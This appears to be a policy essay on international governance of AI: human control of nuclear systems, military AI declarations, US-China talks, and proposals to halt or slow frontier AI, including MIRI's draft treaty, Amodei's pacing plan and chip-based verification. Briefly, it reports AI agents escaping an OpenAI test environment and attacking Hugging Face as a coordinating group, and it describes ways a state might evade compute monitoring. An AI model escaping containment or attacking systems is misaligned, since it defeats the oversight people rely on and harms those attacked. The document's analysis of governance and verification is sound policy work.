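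Requiring a human to make the final decision also doesn't restrict how AI is used beforehand. AI could still interpret radar signals, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false warning of attack reaches leaders once every five years, and that they believe one in 50 such warnings. Over 50 years, the chance that they believe at least one is about 18%. If confidence in AI makes them believe one in ten, the chance rises to about 65%, even though a human makes the decision every time. The Lima statement addresses the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war on its own, but it does much less about bad advice or leaders having too little time to think.

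In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control over these systems as well as over the decision to fire. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

A government may oppose the resolution without wanting machines to launch missiles. American and Russian reluctance probably has more to do with not wanting other countries to influence how they run their arsenals. A useful next step would have to cover warning systems. For example, governments could agree never to treat an AI system's warning as confirmed until a separate system with different software and data has also detected the attack. This would delay their response to a real attack, but a country with submarines at sea does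 not need to decide within minutes because it can retaliate later.

### Declarations without legal force

Governments have also made voluntary promises about military AI in general. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Signatories agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other countries signed.

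A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States supported a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

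This trend is discouraging and hard to explain by the burden of signing, since the declarations have no legal force and nobody checks whether signatories keep them. Governments may take such promises more seriously as they become more specific, or the two largest military powers may no longer see much benefit in appearing to cooperate.

Voluntary promises can still do some good if they cover things that armies want anyway. Unreliable weapons endanger the soldiers who use them, so armies have their own reason to test them properly, and sharing testing methods could prevent some accidents. But a promise not to give AI more autonomy is different, because in Hendrycks's example the side that breaks it wins the war. A declaration alone can't remove that advantage, though it might help in the narrow case where each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so.

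### The United States and China in 2026

Since the United States and China have lost interest in the summits, their direct talks matter more. After their leaders met in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel is the measure best suited to an existing danger. If another AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into a Chinese power company or a Pentagon network, the two governments would have a way to discuss it before either retaliated.

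A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Governments sometimes refuse contact to show anger, so hotlines are least dependable in the crises they set them up for.

The content of the messages matters too, because a bare denial proves nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that an innocent government has an 80% chance of sharing technical details that help the victim stop the escaped agent, while a guilty one has only a 10% chance. If the details arrive, the victim should lower its estimate of deliberate attack to about 11%. The channel would therefore be far more useful if the two countries agreed in advance what evidence to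 share. That could be difficult, because the details might reveal weaknesses in the sender's own AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on the military use of AI as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

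Bessent described the requirement for human involvement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, which would apply to every drone choosing a target. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would permit a fully automated campaign as long as a person ordered it to begin. The American and Israeli attack on Iran would easily have met the second requirement.

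Neither version appears in the written statements released after the talks, according to Voice of America, so it is impossible to say which one China accepted or whether its leaders would describe the conversation the same way. Nobody can verify compliance with an agreement that has no text. A spoken understanding could still be a useful basis for negotiation, and the Lima statement shows that the two governments can agree on written wording on this subject when they want to. Negotiators would first need to settle whether "involved" means that a person can refuse.

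In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI, and that the understanding had nothing to do with that competition. He was probably right that the two were unrelated. If China feared that the American lead was about to become permanent, it might consider attacking while it still could. A rule requiring human involvement would not prevent such a war, because humans would decide to start it.

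## Proposed agreements to limit the most powerful AI

Rules about weapons don't remove that motive for war. If a government fears that its rival will soon have a superintelligence, only an agreement that stops or slows the rival's project would reassure it. Such an agreement would also give developers more time to learn how to control what they build. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint".

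The main proposals would do this in different ways:

| Design | What it would restrain | Who would have to join first |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training of more capable general AI | The United States and China |
| Slower pace | The speed at which companies improve AI | The leading companies |
| Inspectorate | Nothing by itself; it checks limits set by states | States with large data centres |
| Shared project | Rival projects, by replacing them with one | States able to build superintelligence |

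### Stopping

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published in November 2025. MIRI mainly wants to keep AI from taking over the world. But it notes that people who don't fear a takeover might still support a halt, for instance to prevent new weapons that would tempt states to strike first.

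Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and using more of them generally produces a more capable model. The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. By MIRI's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. Nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and MIRI sets the limit low because it thinks setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

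People could keep using existing models and developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, but governments would also ban research into making general AI more capable. The halt could last for decades. MIRI suggests lifting it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems, and perhaps only for a single project under global monitoring.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the council in charge. They would press other countries to join and would deny AI chips to those that refused. Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means, presumably including sabotage and force, to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the violator's work.

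MIRI admits that the political will for this does not exist and proposes working toward it in stages, starting with transparency. It also warns that AI progress could make the plan inadequate, because once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI may already have reached that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

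### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow this process, known as recursive self-improvement, without stopping AI development. Industry support for the idea had been growing for months. In June two of his colleagues called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. On 28 July senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked for government help to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Their statement attributed the difficulty of slowing down to competition, which, in The Decoder's summary, puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down on its own.

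Besides self-improvement, Amodei was worried by the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. They worked as a group, and some sacrificed themselves for its success. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
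2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on slowing down.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress, and compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. But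 a speed limit could have loopholes, as did the 1972 freeze on launchers, which left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested a specific speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would be required by law to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait immediately as an experiment. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project. The estimates are medians with large uncertainty.

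| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that even the longer waiting period would add only a fraction of that time, although Amodei would let a government agency extend the waiting period. Lifland also estimates that delaying a model's initial training by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

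Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will do a great deal of good. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan would test China's intentions instead of assuming them. But pausing would use up some of the American lead, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could prolong the talks.

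Critics also question who would enforce a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely, but evaluators invited in by Anthropic have no such power behind them. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected the two companies of wanting to set the terms of their own safety rules. The lack of enforcement is a good objection to the voluntary first step but a weaker one to the whole plan. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

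### Inspectors and shared laboratories

An agreement between states would need inspectors whom both sides trusted. In 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres supported an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). The paper proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

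The IAEA monitors nuclear material but doesn't prevent a country from building a bomb. Governments declare their material, inspectors check that none has gone missing, and the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. An AI agency could check data centres in a similar way, but somebody else would have to set the limits and punish violators. Inspections can also miss undeclared work. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared facilities, and inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

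Chemical weapons inspections may be a better precedent for dealing with companies, because inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. But an AI company, unlike a chemical plant, can send its most dangerous product abroad over the internet.

A shared project would instead try to remove the reason for racing. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and ban all similar work elsewhere. The consortium resembles the international authority in the Baruch Plan and has the same advantage, which is that any advanced project outside it would obviously be illegal.

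Joint ownership would offer no protection, however, if the consortium's AI escaped human control. MIRI rejects a shared project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe. Members would also have to trust that no one would take over the laboratory or copy its work. A shared project might therefore end the race without making superintelligence safe. A halt might leave time to solve that problem, but it would not settle who eventually builds superintelligence.

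### Starting with a few states

Any of these arrangements could begin with a few countries, but the time gained would depend on which ones joined. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A pact between the two would therefore gain much more time than one without China, and could give them time to bring in all other countries.

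Amodei's plan to slow AI would start with the democracies. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing described the plan in those terms. The Decoder had made a similar criticism of his June essay, which presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that shut out autocracies with export controls.

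His approach lets democracies begin sooner, and if export controls lengthen their lead, they can slow down for longer without falling behind. But a longer lead might persuade China to attack or to build advanced AI in secret, so an alliance meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI could make war more likely.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. These are small steps, but they do not require either country to trust the other. Larger steps will be difficult while leaders believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes this belief to many American policymakers. Accepting second place is irrational if the belief is true, but if it is false, both countries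 could slow down at much less risk to themselves.

### How verification would work

MIRI's plan for checking compliance focuses on chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones and inspectors can find them much more easily than software.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Finding those already sold would be harder, and governments would have to combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, spying, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

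Critics of this step argue that old chips will soon be a tiny share of the total. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days, however many chips the rest of the world had. The cluster would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, which a government could probably pass off as a factory's consumption.

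Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips at a data centre are training a new model or running an old one. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a model does. Newer methods make the two harder to tell apart, because part of a model's training now consists of running it on problems and rewarding it for the ones it solves. MIRI expects inspectors to need physical access at first, and wants researchers to develop tamper-resistant on-chip devices that could replace some inspections.

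For runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. A developer would have to explain these records, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to see whether they got the same result. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a secret run used 1% of the chips at a large site, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

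MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could keep track of these researchers by interviewing them, and protect those who report violations. This is the least precise part of MIRI's plan, since inspectors can count chips but can't see what a researcher is thinking about.

These checks would support one another. A government might hide chips or invent an explanation for its electricity use, but it would also need hundreds of people to keep quiet. If each of 200 staff had an independent 1% chance per year of telling someone, the secret would have an 87% chance of coming out within a year. A state could lower those odds considerably by threatening staff members' families, which would make verification less reliable in dictatorships.

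### Better algorithms and secret ones

Even perfect chip counting would gradually become ineffective at limiting AI if research continued. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that now requires 10^24 operations would require fewer than 10^22 after a little over four years, so developers could reach it without asking for approval.

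The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After two more years of algorithmic progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than seven months. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to train one. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try, so it wants to ban the algorithmic research instead.

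Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret, or an approach to AI that needs few chips, could ruin an agreement without warning. The draft is therefore much better at stopping a rival from catching up by building larger data centres than at stopping it from catching up by finding more efficient methods.

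A cheat could also divide the work among clusters small enough to escape monitoring. A hundred clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could together perform 10^24 operations in 18 days if they exchanged data efficiently. In practice, communicating over the internet would slow them down, and inspectors might notice the purchases or the traffic. Even so, intelligence agencies would probably need to help enforce the limit on separate clusters.

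MIRI acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information. An inspector who sees how a company trains its models could pass on the methods, and a data centre may also hold military secrets. Negotiators faced the same problem with atomic plants in 1946. Devices that report only how much computation a chip has performed would help, as long as both governments believed nobody had tampered with them.

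### What states would give up

A halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI. Amodei takes this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose, using invented figures, that more advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year halt would then lead to 10 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point to save as many lives on average. People who think the risk is 5% would find the halt worthwhile if it removed at least a fortieth of that risk, but those who think the risk is one in 10,000 would not, because even eliminating it would save too few lives. MIRI's draft would reduce the loss by allowing existing models and specialised medical AI.

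Countries that are behind have a different complaint, which is that an agreement would keep them behind. A speed limit could do this even if it applied equally to everyone. If one country is six months ahead and both then advance at half their former speed, the gap in ability stays the same but takes twelve months to close. A halt would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would also let the leader keep its better models. MIRI nonetheless lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its plan. China would probably want something in return for accepting a limit, such as access to the leader's models or chips, and export controls make that hard to offer.

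An agreement could also concentrate power. MIRI's proposal would have governments monitor data centres and track researchers, under a council that began with two members. MIRI concedes that authoritarian governments could abuse this, but argues that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone at all. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away, the agreement would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that was not imminent. Narrow powers and an expiry date would reduce the harm from that mistake, although anyone planning to evade the limits would know how long to wait.

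### Enforcement that could start a war

A government can break an agreement openly as well as in secret. MIRI's draft would leave data centres in place, so a government that did this could act quickly. In about a month, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the ban allows. By comparison, Baruch expected a country that seized an atomic plant to need a year to build a bomb. MIRI accepts that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would delay a violator by perhaps a decade or more, but it chose not to demand this because people would lose the use of existing AI.

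A month is very little time for sanctions to work, so other states might feel they had to attack. Attacking a small country might not cause a major war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting one, though Iraq then put more effort into its secret weapons programme. But bombing data centres in China or the United States could lead to nuclear war, which the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

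An agreed limit has an advantage over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Inspectors could show that a violation was real, and the violator would have accepted the rule in advance. This should lead to fewer mistaken attacks, though attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous. Between the United States and China, the most credible penalty is probably that if one resumes the race, the other will too. That would deter a government that fears the race more than it hopes to win it, but a treaty would offer little protection against any other government.

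### What leaders told the United Nations

The proposals received more attention than ever at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, describes the week. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing". President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland also wanted stronger controls, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

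On Wednesday Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for global cooperation on AI at the Security Council. They warned that humans could lose control of AI and that it could fall into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026) reported that Amodei promised Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, and that Altman said the industry must not refuse to slow down just because AI's benefits are so great. Both statements left AI companies to decide when slowing down was necessary.

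Trump's position rules out a global treaty for now, but other agreements remain possible. In the same month, his government announced its AI dialogue with China and the channel for reporting incidents. It evidently prefers dealing directly with its main rival to accepting an international body's rules. MIRI's draft would also begin with the United States and China.

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to act without waiting for a treaty. It calls on every country to license AI systems, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and deny market access to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Even countries with no leading AI company could deny market access. A large market such as the European Union might influence American companies this way, but it would have little influence over a military project that doesn't sell anything.

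No government is known to have adopted a binding limit on how powerful AI may become or how fast it may advance. Amodei says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which falls short of requiring them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the American Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The EU's AI Act is already in force and places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It does not forbid training above that threshold, which is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training.
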